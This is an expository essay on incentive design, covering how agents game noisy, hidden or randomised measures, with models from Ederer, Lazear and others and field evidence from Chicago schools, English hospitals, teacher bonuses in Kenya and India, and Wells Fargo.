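When γ = 1.3, it costs about 0.87 to make a car just below the legal standard look like the best possible car. Without falsification, that car already has a 13% chance of approval, so the manufacturer would gain only 0.87 by falsifying, which is not enough to make it worthwhile. When γ = 1, even the worst car could profitably be made to reach the top standard if that guaranteed approval. The regulator therefore rejects a fifth of the legal cars at random. This reduces the gain from falsification, so she doesn't have to give low-quality cars as high a chance of approval to deter it.

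The randomness in this test helps cars that are close to the standard, but not those far below it. The regulator needs to commit only to the test, not to how she uses its result. If the test reports just "approve" or "reject", following its recommendation is her best choice given the information she has. This is an advantage over Braverman and Garg's lottery, in which the principal knows exactly whom she is accepting by chance.

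The result depends on Perez-Richet and Skreta's assumption that one large upward falsification costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it. The cost of d² in the pass-mark example breaks this condition, because adding 10 points at once costs 100, while adding 5 points twice costs 50. Perez-Richet and Skreta also find that a regulator who can detect falsification can do better by making a good result count for less the more falsification she detects. This helps most when falsification costs are low, which is also when a test without detection performs worst.

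### Noise in repeated reports

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who receives regular reports from a startup and repeatedly decides whether to keep funding it. The investor wants to keep funding the startup only if it is good. A good startup produces strong reports naturally, but a bad one can produce equally strong reports by, for example, paying for promotions that inflate its number of users. The reports also contain noise.

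If the investor can act quickly, she does better with an intermediate amount of noise in the startup's reports than with pure noise or almost none. She learns nothing from pure noise, and nearly exact reports leave her no better off. When reports are nearly exact, a bad startup that reported honestly would be found out almost at once, so it imitates a good one almost perfectly when its funding is in danger. The investor knows this and gives strong reports little credit. She may still learn something about the startup, but never enough to change her decision.

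The result reverses if the investor can withdraw only at rare intervals. A bad startup then gains less from imitation, because its funding will probably continue for some time whatever it reports. As the reports become more exact, the investor's payoff approaches what she would get if she knew the startup's type from the beginning. Slow decisions therefore act as a commitment, and Ekmekci and colleagues find that an investor with precise reports can gain from acting more slowly. The less often an investor can act, for example because her board seldom meets, the more reason she has to ask for exact reports rather than accept noisy ones.

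### When only the best result counts

All of these benefits assume that each agent gets one draw of the noise at a time. If he can enter several times and only his best result counts, noise gives him a new way to game the measure. When his entries are equally good, extra ones would gain him nothing under an exact measure. But if the measure has independent, normally distributed errors, the expected error in his best result rises from 0 with one entry to 0.56 standard deviations with two and 1.54 with ten.

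In the pass-mark example with a standard deviation of 10, an agent whose natural score is 40 has a 16% chance of reaching 50 in one attempt. Without any faking, his chance rises to 29% with two attempts and 82% with ten. A principal who added the noise to discourage faking would have to limit the number of attempts, or count the average score instead of the best.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in public rankings of AI models. On the platform Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The platform estimates each model's quality from the votes and ranks the models by these estimates. Many models are close in quality. When the study appeared, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth. A modest amount of luck in the votes can therefore move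 a model several places.

A company can exploit that luck by submitting several copies of the same model, which Hays and colleagues call clones. Each clone collects its own votes, so it gives the company another chance of a lucky score. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. An extra clone also changes the competition for the other entries, which could help or hurt the company, but the researchers prove that this effect is small when there are enough models and votes. The company then benefits from adding a copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking it cares about.

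Simulations estimated the size of the advantage by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and generating new votes. Adding a single clone raised some models by seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, where luck matters more, and went mainly to models with several close rivals. The simulations show what a company could gain, but they aren't evidence that any company has done this. They also assume that the platform's statistical model of voting is correct, which favors the platform.

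The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. The platform still estimates scores from the votes, but then lowers the score of any model that outscores one its company ranked higher. If a company submits two clones, it has to rank one above the other. The higher-ranked clone keeps its score, and the other can't finish above it. The company's best result is therefore the score of a clone it picked in advance, which on average is no higher than a single entry's score. The platform doesn't need to detect which models are copies.

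Hays and colleagues prove that when there are many models and many votes per pair, a company can gain very little by doing anything other than submitting each distinct model once. If companies rank their models correctly, the adjustment never increases the largest error in the scores.

But a company may not want to rank its models correctly. Suppose it has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and hopes to come first among open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model higher, an unlucky score for that model could lower the open one's score, so it may put the open model first. The researchers suggest applying the adjustment separately within each ranking, so that a closed model can't affect the ranking of open ones. A company may also be wrong about which of its models is better. For that case, they propose that the platform follow the company's order only while the votes leave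 real doubt about which model is better.

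## Why keep agents uncertain about what will be rewarded?

In 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should have no way of knowing which part of the syllabus examiners would test. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he wrote that this would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

Many institutions now keep people uncertain about what will be checked or rewarded. An early version of the paper by Ederer and colleagues lists speed cameras, airport security checks and tax audits, which authorities often place or time at random. Economists who run experiments often pay participants for one task drawn at random, so that they concentrate on every task. The law school rankings in *U.S. News* had led some schools to create jobs for their own graduates, and in 2010 the magazine said it would stop being "totally transparent"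 about key details of its method.

Bentham's examiners had to leave some topics out, because no examination can cover a whole syllabus. Ederer and colleagues ask whether a principal who can measure everything she cares about should ever hide what she will reward.

### Two tasks and a private preference

Suppose a dean wants her lecturers to teach and to do research. Half of them find teaching easier and half find research easier, but only the lecturer knows which group he belongs to. If a is his effort on the easier task and b his effort on the harder one, his cost is

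(a + λb)²/2,

where λ is greater than 1. With λ = 1.2, a unit of effort on the harder task tires him as much as 1.2 units on the easier one.

The dean values balance. A lecturer's work is worth

(δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1)

to her. When δ = 1, only the sum of the two efforts matters, and as δ rises, more depends on the task he neglects. She has a noisy measure of each task, and lecturers dislike risk, as in the earlier linear model. Ederer and colleagues also assume that she can't split the job and give teaching to one person and research to another.

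If she announces the same rate for both tasks, every lecturer does only the one he finds easier. At a rate of 0.45 on each, he chooses a = 0.45 and b = 0. By the equal compensation principle, she must pay λ times as much for the harder task to make him willing to do both, but she doesn't know which task is harder for him.

### Why a choice of contracts doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to let lecturers reveal their preference by choosing between two contracts. Contract A, meant for those who find teaching easier, pays 1 per unit of teaching and 1.2 per unit of research. Contract B, meant for the others, reverses these rates. Both carry the same risk, so risk doesn't affect the comparison.

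A lecturer who finds teaching easier chooses B. Under A, teaching and research pay him equally well relative to their cost to him. He chooses amounts of teaching, a, and research, b, such that a + 1.2b = 1. He earns 1 and bears a cost of 0.5, which leaves him 0.5. Under B, teaching pays 1.2, so he does 1.2 units of it and no research. He earns 1.44 and bears a cost of 0.72, which leaves him 0.72. His colleagues who find research easier choose A for the same reason, so every lecturer picks the wrong contract and neglects the task he finds harder.

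The dean could add a fixed sum of slightly more than 0.22 to contract A, so that the natural teachers choose it. But this raises A's worth to the natural researchers from 0.72 to 0.94, compared with 0.5 from B, so they still choose A and do no teaching. If she then adds 0.44 to B so that the natural researchers choose it, B is worth 1.16 to the natural teachers, who switch back to B.

Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of announced linear contracts, whatever the rates and fixed sums, can get both types to work on both tasks. Any contract that makes one type willing to do both tasks pays more for the task he finds harder. The other type finds that task easier, so the contract is always worth more to him than to the first type. At best, the dean can get balanced work from one type and pay the other enough to stay with a different contract, or let both types specialise.

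Even a slight preference causes this failure. Suppose δ = 3, the errors in the two measures are independent and rσ² = 0.08. If lecturers found the tasks equally hard, the formulas would give the dean a profit of about 0.108 from each lecturer. If λ is even slightly above 1, the best menu gives her only about 0.063. Profit falls abruptly because a lecturer with no preference will divide his time as she asks, but one with even a slight preference will move all his effort to the task he likes unless the rates exactly offset that preference.

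### How a random draw produces balance

The dean can instead announce that a fair draw between two formulas will decide which task pays more. Under one formula, pay depends on teaching at rate β and on research at rate kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. The other formula swaps the two rates. Lecturers know both formulas and the odds, but must choose their efforts before they learn which one applies. Ederer and colleagues call this ex ante randomisation.

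When β = 1 and k = 0, the lecturer's pay depends on only one task, chosen at random. If he puts more effort into the easier task, he earns more when the draw selects it and less when the draw selects the harder one. Because he dislikes risk, an extra dollar is worth more to him when the draw selects the harder task, and only effort on that task would earn it. He can therefore insure himself by doing more of the harder task. If he did equal amounts of both, the draw would not affect his expected pay.

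Full insurance would be too expensive, since the harder task costs him more. With the exponential utility assumed earlier, a dollar in the bad outcome is worth e^(r(a−b)) times as much to him as a dollar in the good one. He shifts effort towards the harder task until this ratio equals λ, the ratio of the two tasks' costs. The gap in efforts is then ln(λ)/r. For other values of β and k, it is

a − b = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)].

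Total effort, counting each unit on the harder task λ times because it costs λ times as much, is

a + λb = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ).

The second equation holds because the lecturer works until the gain from one more unit of effort on both tasks equals its marginal cost. The gain is β + kβ whatever the draw, and the marginal cost is (1 + λ)(a + λb). Because the gain is certain, his aversion to risk affects how he divides his effort but not the total.

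Both equations hold only if he does some of each task. This requires k to be below 1/λ, because otherwise even the less favourable formula gives him no reason to do the harder task. He must also be risk-averse enough. The table uses λ = 1.2, k = 0 and β = 1, and total effort is about 0.45 in every row.

| Scheme | Risk aversion r | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task | Risk premium for the draw |
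|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both, announced | any | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Random draw | 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Random draw | 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.001 |
| Random draw | very high | 0.21 | 0.21 | almost 0 |

A more cautious lecturer balances his work more, so the draw leaves him with less risk to bear. This explains the last column, even though people who dislike risk more should demand more for bearing the same amount.

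### What the uncertainty costs

The premium for the draw is small in this example, but the draw also increases the risk from errors in the measures. When k = 0, all of a lecturer's pay depends on one noisy score at a rate of 1. Under the announced scheme, it depends on two scores at a rate of 0.45 each, and their independent errors partly cancel. The draw therefore makes the variance of his pay from these errors about 2.4 times as large.

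The dean can reduce this cost by raising k, so that both scores count whichever formula applies, but lecturers then have less reason to balance their work. At k = 1 the two formulas are identical and the uncertainty disappears. Ederer and colleagues find that, for a given total effort, the dean should set a lower k when she values balance more, when lecturers mind risk less (holding rσ² constant), or when the errors are small or closely correlated.

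Whether the dean gains from the draw depends heavily on how much lecturers dislike risk. Suppose again that δ = 3, λ = 1.2 and rσ² = 0.08, with independent errors. Under the paper's formulas, her profit from each lecturer would be about 0.086 if she knew his type. The best announced menu gives her about 0.045. With the best choice of β and k, the draw gives her about 0.061 if r = 4 but only about 0.037 if r = 1. So the draw recovers some of the profit she loses by not knowing the lecturer's type when r = 4, but she should keep the announced menu when r = 1.

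Her profit under the draw comes closest to what she would make with full knowledge when lecturers have only a slight preference between tasks, when they are very averse to risk and the measures are accurate, or when the errors in the measures are tiny or almost perfectly correlated. If she is slightly wrong about λ, efforts change only a little under the draw, but a menu designed to produce balance fails abruptly. Ederer and colleagues find that the main results still hold when the tasks are close but imperfect substitutes for the agent.

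They also prove that an announced contract is better in any of these cases:

- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both equally easy, and the errors in the two measures are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent minds risk too little for the draw to make him do both.
- The principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference between tasks (δ ≤ λ).

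The condition about risk limits how far this advice applies to regulators. A lecturer whose salary is at stake has good reason to insure himself, but a large company that deals with many regulators and customers may treat one unpredictable assessment as a minor gamble. If the company is nearly indifferent to risk, it will consider only the average reward for each activity, and a random draw will not change how it divides its effort.

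Lecturers who balance their work because of the draw also do slightly less in total, because they move some of their effort to the task that tires them more. Their total effort stays the same when weighted by how tiring each task is. In the example above, the unweighted sum of the two efforts falls from 0.45 under the announced scheme to 0.43 with the draw when r = 1, and to 0.42 when r = 4.

### A simpler open rule

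Randomising helps the dean only because she restricts herself to linear contracts. For any pair of scores, she could replace the draw with a certain payment that the lecturer likes just as well. With β = 1 and k = 0, a lecturer with scores x₁ and x₂ would receive

−(1/r) ln[(e^(−rx₁) + e^(−rx₂))/2],

plus the same fixed sum as before. If r = 4 and his scores are 1 and 0, this comes to about 0.17. The draw would give him an even chance of 1 or nothing, which costs the dean 0.5 on average. If both scores are 0.5, he receives 0.5 under either scheme. The certain payment gives him exactly the same reason to balance his work and costs her less.

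Ederer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They defend the draw by arguing that such contracts are hard to describe and understand, and cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people facing complicated incentive schemes chose efforts further from the ones that would have paid them most. That is a fair objection to the formula above, which also requires the dean to know r. But as r rises, the formula approaches paying for the lower of the two scores, which is an easy rule to understand.

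The same rule appears in another form in the 2014 version of their work, where the principal sees both scores before choosing between the two linear formulas. She chooses the cheaper one, which puts more weight on the lower score. A lecturer who neglects a task therefore makes that task more likely to count. Compared with the draw, this scheme narrows the gap between his efforts on the two tasks, exposes him to less risk and gives her at least as much profit. When k = 0, she always pays for the lower score, so she could announce that rule from the start.

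A related model by MacDonald and Marx, in which each task either succeeds or fails, has a similar result. The more the principal needs both tasks done, the more the best contract raises the reward for success on one when the other also succeeds. A random draw would achieve nothing in that model because effort changes the chance of a reward rather than its size, so a lecturer can't insure himself by doing more of the neglected task.

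If a principal already has usable measures of both tasks, she should consider openly rewarding balance before she turns to a lottery. A lottery has a clearer advantage when measurement is expensive, because she can draw one task, measure only that one and still give agents a reason to work on both. With many tasks, Ederer and colleagues find that rewarding fewer of them has much the same effect as lowering k, because it gives agents a stronger reason to balance their effort but exposes them to more risk.

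### When to announce the test

Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) considers a principal who can't check everything and must decide whether to reveal what she will check. The agents have no private information, and the argument holds even if they don't mind risk.

His first example is speeding. Suppose a road is 100 miles long, a driver gains 10 from speeding on each mile, and the fine is 100 for each mile on which an officer catches him. Each of the 20 officers can watch one mile. If the police publish the officers' locations, the driver obeys the limit on those 20 miles and speeds on the other 80. If they keep the locations secret, the expected fine on every mile is 20, which is more than the driver gains, so he obeys the limit everywhere.

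With only five officers, publishing their locations works better. Under secrecy, the expected fine on each mile is 5, so the driver speeds on every mile. If the locations are published, he slows down on the five miles that have an officer. In this example, secrecy deters speeding with more than ten officers, or with five if the fine rises above 200. Lazear concludes more generally that secrecy is better when police are abundant or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

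The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose a course has ten topics and the exam covers two. A correct answer is worth 10 to a pupil. In the same units, the effort of learning a topic is 1 for a quick pupil and 4 for a slow one. If the teacher announces the two topics, both pupils learn only those two. If she keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 2 on average. The quick pupil then learns all ten topics and the slow one learns none.

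The worry about "teaching to the test" applies to quick pupils, who would have learned more if they had not known what would be tested. The reply that knowing something is better than knowing nothing applies to slower pupils, so Lazear would tell those who find learning difficult exactly what the test requires, which concentrates their incentives on a few topics. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004), recommends clearly defined tests for younger children and less clearly defined ones for more advanced students.

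A teacher can also reveal part of the plan by saying that both questions will come from a list of four topics. Each listed topic is then worth 5 on average, which is enough for the slow pupil to learn all four, twice as many as when she names the exact two. The quick pupil also learns four. In a mixed class, complete secrecy produces more total learning than the list only if more than 40% of the pupils are quick, and even then the slow pupils learn nothing.

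Secrecy helps in these examples because the reward is larger than necessary, so it can be spread over more topics. A slow pupil needs an expected reward of only 4 to learn a topic, so a certain reward of 10 is more than enough. Secrecy fails when the reward is too small to spread. If a school makes its exam unpredictable and the expected reward no longer justifies the effort of learning, its weaker pupils may give up.

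A principal can also withhold information about the work itself. A 2015 paper by Philippe Jehiel, summarised by Ederer and colleagues, shows that she may gain by not telling agents how important particular tasks are. Suppose half of a technician's inspections are critical. His employer rechecks 80% of the critical ones and 20% of the rest, and fines him 10 if she finds careless work. Taking care costs him 4. If he knows which inspections are critical, his expected fine for carelessness is 8 on those and 2 on the others, so he takes care only on the critical ones. If he can't tell them apart, his expected fine for carelessness is 5 on every inspection, so he always takes care.

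The drawback is that a technician who doesn't know which inspections are critical can't give them the extra attention they deserve. Jehiel shows that the gain in incentives can outweigh this loss, but not that it always does. An employer who wants critical jobs done quite differently from ordinary ones has a strong reason to tell the technician which is which.

### Leaks and repetition

All of these schemes fail if agents discover what will count. Suppose the dean makes the random draw at the start of the year, and someone in her office reveals that only teaching will be rewarded. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, among the lecturers who hear of it, natural teachers do 1 unit of teaching, natural researchers do about 0.69, and neither group does any research. The leak also benefits lecturers with friends in the office, regardless of the quality of their work.

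She can prevent such leaks by making the draw after lecturers have finished their work. She may not need to promise a fair draw either. Ederer and colleagues show that the result is the same if she chooses the odds while lecturers are choosing their efforts. If lecturers thought she favoured teaching, they would do more of it on average, and she would then prefer to reward research, so she would keep to the odds they expect only if those odds were even.

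Hiding a fixed rule is a less durable way to keep agents uncertain than making a new random draw each year. Agents can work out a fixed rule by comparing their results over several years, hiring former employees as advisers or testing small changes to see what happens. Last year's draw doesn't help them predict this year's. The benefit of hiding a rule is therefore likely to fade, starting with the agents who have the most money and the best contacts.

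### Secrecy, honest agents and reasons

Hiding the rule can also cause people who deserve to pass to fail. In the earlier pass-mark example, an examiner who wanted to pass everyone with a natural score of at least 50 could set the mark at 60 to allow for gaming. Suppose she now hides that mark and agents assume it is 50. Agents with natural scores from 50 to 60 add nothing, and they all fail. Agents from 40 to 50 fake their way up to 50 and fail too. A tenth of all agents fail when they should pass, and the faking takes as much effort as it did under the open rule.

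Research on automated decisions has similarly found that transparency can improve accuracy. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, a 2021 paper by Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues, finds that an open rule designed to withstand gaming can make fewer errors than a hidden one. Qiaochu Wang and colleagues find that publishing an algorithm may improve its predictions even when people can game it with little effort. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) cite both papers in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Secrecy reduces gaming by people who would misuse the information, but it also stops others from responding as the designer intended.

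Cofone and Strandburg raise another problem, which the economic models leave out. A bank or employer that uses an algorithm is the principal in its dealings with applicants, but they argue that it is also, to varying degrees, an agent of the public. It may claim to keep its algorithm secret to prevent gaming when it actually wants to hide errors, bias or careless design. Their opening example is a system Amazon developed to screen job applications, which systematically disadvantaged women. They conclude that courts and regulators should not accept claims about gaming at face value.

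Their definition of gaming is also narrower than the one many companies use. It covers only behaviour that is bad for society and wins people favourable decisions they don't deserve. An applicant is not gaming if he learns that a lender values steady repayment and then repays more steadily, or if he uses what he knows about the rule to avoid an unjustified rejection. A company that hides its rule prevents this useful behaviour along with the fraud.

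Much of what the public needs to know would not help anyone cheat. Cofone and Strandburg propose that decision-makers disclose how often their systems make mistakes, what kinds they make, and how decisions differ between social groups. An applicant can't raise his score by learning that a lender wrongly rejects 12% of good borrowers. If the figures showed large differences between groups, or far more mistakes of one kind than another, the decision-maker would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. They argue that even where gaming is a real danger, a regulator can usually require decision-makers to disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices.

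The legal proposal would also vary the amount of disclosure by recipient. Applicants, competitors and the general public use different information for different purposes, so a rule about what to publish need not apply to what an applicant or a court can see. The proposal does not measure how much gaming each kind of disclosure would cause. Disclosure made the standard rules less accurate in the Kenyan experiment, but participants there received the exact formula and a calculator, which is far more than error rates or a description of the data.

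People who are denied a loan or a job also have a claim to know why, whether or not explaining the decision makes the system more accurate. Without reasons, they can't correct a mistake in their records or learn what they would need to change. It is hard to give reasons while keeping a fixed rule hidden, because every honest explanation reveals part of the rule to later applicants.

A random draw with published odds avoids that difficulty. The dean can publish both formulas in advance and, after the year ends, tell each lecturer which one applied and how she calculated his pay. If she makes one draw for everyone, lecturers with identical scores receive identical pay. A lecturer who did excellent research in a year when teaching counted may still feel he deserved better, and the dean can only reply that he knew the odds when he chose how to spend his time.

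## What happened when schools, hospitals and firms changed their measures?

Field researchers have shown that people game strong incentives, and some have shown that bonuses draw effort away from unmeasured work. These findings do not prove that a principal gains by weakening or blurring an incentive. If test scores matter less, a teacher who stops changing pupils' answers may also prepare lessons less carefully.

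### Gaming under strong incentives

Until 1996, Chicago's public schools used a multiple-choice test mainly to tell teachers and parents how children were progressing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. If a school on probation didn't improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade.

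Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), estimated how often teachers or administrators cheated, for example by altering answer sheets. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for improbable answer patterns, such as many pupils giving an identical block of answers. In honest classes these two signs are almost unrelated, so an excess of classes with both suggests cheating. Among more than 35,000 classes, they estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% cheated on at least one test each year, depending on how they defined a suspicious result. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they altered six answers for half the pupils in simulated classes.

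In 2002 the district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much scores had risen since the previous year, in the test's units.

| Type of class | Reading, original test | Reading, retest | Maths, original test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
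| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All classes in the district | 14.3 | – | 16.9 | – |

The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half of their reading gains, while classes with ordinary answers kept theirs. A district could not have distinguished a very good teacher from a dishonest one using the original scores alone.

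Jacob and Levitt tested whether the 1996 reforms increased cheating by comparing low-achieving classes, which were most at risk under the new rules, with higher-achieving ones. By their strictest definition, 1.1% of classes cheated on any given subject test. In classes one standard deviation below average, they estimate that the threat of probation raised this rate by 0.43 percentage points and the new promotion rule by about 0.65. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. Cheating rose in the low-achieving classes even though the district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during these years.

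A surgeon can improve a published success rate without falsifying anything, by declining the patients most likely to die. New York began to publish each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon usually knows more about a patient than the state's database records. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, judging how ill they were by their use of hospitals in the previous year. After publication, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7% to 5.3% less ill relative to bypass patients elsewhere, but there was no such decline in illness among heart attack patients, whom hospitals have to admit.

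Following all heart attack patients, including those who had no operation, gives a better measure of the harm. The share who had bypass surgery rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the increase was only among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and deaths within a year rose by 0.8 points in one of two versions of the analysis. Average hospital spending per patient rose by about 4%.

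Earlier research, mostly on New York, had credited the report cards with dramatic improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues point out that the death rate among people who have surgery can fall even as more of the people who need it die. They found one benefit, that severely ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, but still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

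There is evidence of both large reported improvements and widespread gaming under a star-rating scheme in England's National Health Service (NHS). From 2001 the government gave each NHS trust, which runs hospitals or ambulances, a public star rating based on about 50 targets. Managers of trusts that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) brings together official figures, inspections and surveys from the scheme's first few years.

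The official figures improved. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody on the waiting list for a planned hospital admission in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings.

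Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05, hospitals recorded meeting the four-hour target for 96% of emergency patients, but only 77% of patients surveyed said it had been met for them.

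In the investigations that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

At least part of the reduction in long waits for hospital care in England seems to have been real. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared changes in the proportion of people on the waiting list who had waited more than 6, 9 or 12 months in England and in Scotland, which had a similar health service but no such targets. The results depended partly on whether they used published or unpublished data, but with both, the targets reduced long waits relative to Scotland. A principal who avoided strong targets to prevent gaming would also have given up this improvement.

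### Did unmeasured work suffer?

One English hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. New and returning patients needed the same appointment slots, so the measured work directly displaced the unmeasured work.

A later study, quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), estimated that the four-hour emergency target cut waits by 19 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, which was expensive, but mortality fell by 14%. A target for speed can therefore distort medical decisions and still improve patients' health, perhaps because seriously ill people benefit from quick treatment.

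Factory work allows a closer test of whether quantity displaces quality, because an inspector can check both. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013) studied 126 workers in Chinese factories. Managers tracked only how much each worker produced, while the researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. When workers on a flat wage received a bonus for quantity, they produced much more, but quality fell sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only slightly more with the same kind of bonus, and quality did not change. Hong and colleagues also found a statistically significant loss of quality only among the flat-wage workers in the later published version.

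Holmstrom and Milgrom's model may explain why the piece-rate workers' quality held steady. In the model, even a small bonus can move all of an agent's time to the measured task. Piece-rate workers already had a reason to put quantity first, so they may have had little attention left to shift away from quality when the new bonus was added. If so, their stable quality doesn't show that piece rates are harmless, because the damage may have occurred before the experiment. For the same reason, a firm that halved an existing bonus might lose output without regaining quality.

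In schools, two experiments with teacher bonuses had very different results. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a programme that a Dutch charity ran in western Kenya in 1998 and 1999. The charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100 that the government considered in need of help. Teachers won prizes such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary, if their school had one of the highest or most improved average scores on district exams. Pupils who missed an exam counted as having very low scores, so a school could not gain by keeping weak pupils away.

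Scores on the prize formula rose substantially compared with those at the other 50 schools, but two thirds of the increase came from more of the enrolled pupils sitting the exams. Pupils also did better on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but on exams set by the charity, which did not count, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gains were larger on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that pupils had learned how to take the test.

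The teachers' behaviour fits this explanation. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about a fifth of the time, and the prizes did not improve attendance. Teachers offered prizes held more exam preparation sessions but did not set more homework. Three quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had increased homework because of the programme, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils in the comparison schools.

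Glewwe and colleagues found that prizes for Kenyan teachers produced narrow gains, with little sign that teachers did less of their other work. Kenyan schools usually hold preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays, so teachers could add more without cutting lessons. The prizes mostly rewarded the wrong kind of extra effort, as in Baker's model of a distorted measure.

The Indian experiment had more encouraging results. In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that after two years, pupils in schools with teacher bonuses scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in control schools. If scores follow a normal distribution, the maths gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The researchers found no evidence of adverse consequences. The schools with bonuses also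 did better than schools given extra resources of similar value.

The gains in India were larger among pupils who spent longer in the programme. In a working draft, *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan (2011) reported that pupils who completed all five years of primary school in schools that paid bonuses to individual teachers scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in control schools.

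These results can fit the same theory if the tasks competed in some workplaces and not in others. A factory worker who hurries has less time to be careful, and a clinic that gives a slot to a new patient can't also give it to a returning one. But a primary school teacher who teaches pupils to read and calculate well may find it easier to teach them other things, in which case a strong bonus would do no harm.

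The comparison between India and Kenya doesn't prove this explanation. The Kenyan prizes depended on the average score of a whole school, which typically had 12 teachers, so each teacher had less influence over the result than under an individual bonus. The tests may also have differed in how much pupils could gain from practising exam technique. To predict a bonus's effect, a principal needs to know the easiest ways for agents to raise the measure and which other work they might neglect.

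### When a reward became weaker

Most of this evidence comes from places where someone introduced or strengthened a reward. It shows what a principal might avoid by never adopting a strong incentive, but weakening an existing incentive may not reverse its effects. Staff who have learned to game a target may keep doing so, and people who joined for the bonuses may leave. None of these studies tested the effect of deliberately adding noise to a measure, reporting it more coarsely or hiding what will count.

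Wells Fargo is the best-known case of removing a reward, but the bank first tried to police its sales goals. In 2014, according to a former branch manager quoted by Fortune (2016), it introduced a "quality sales report card" that required managers to get customers to activate at least 55% of new debit cards and put money into at least 72.5% of new accounts. The former manager said these requirements were too loose to bring serious reform. Staff could also meet the deposit requirement through simulated funding.

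In September 2016 Wells Fargo (2016) announced that it would end all product sales goals in its retail bank from January 2017. It then brought the date forward to 1 October 2016 (Fortune). The new pay plan relied heavily on team goals and came with closer monitoring of sales (Fox Business, *Will This Strategic Decision Hurt Wells Fargo Over the Long Run?*).

Customers opened 40% fewer checking accounts in December 2016 than a year earlier, although the number of customers actively using a checking account rose by 3% (CNNMoney, 2017). Fewer fake accounts may explain only part of the fall. The scandal itself probably put off new customers, and bankers without a goal may have made less effort to find real ones. The bank had also tightened its controls. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much each cause contributed or how much gaming remained.

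It also isn't clear which part of the old incentive mattered most. In Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo drops product sales goals for retail bankers*, the bank's finance chief said the misconduct was mostly among low performers who were trying to keep their jobs. If he was right, removing the threat of dismissal for missing a goal may have reduced gaming more than cutting bonuses would have. But his account also suited the bank, because it blamed struggling staff.

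The end of the Kenyan prizes allows a better comparison, because Glewwe and colleagues followed the same two groups of schools for another year. The gains on the prize formula did not last, and the remaining differences in exam scores were too small to distinguish from chance. Pupils therefore seem to have lost little lasting knowledge when the prizes ended. Ending them probably didn't free teachers for more useful work either, since the prizes had not reduced teachers' attendance or the homework they set.

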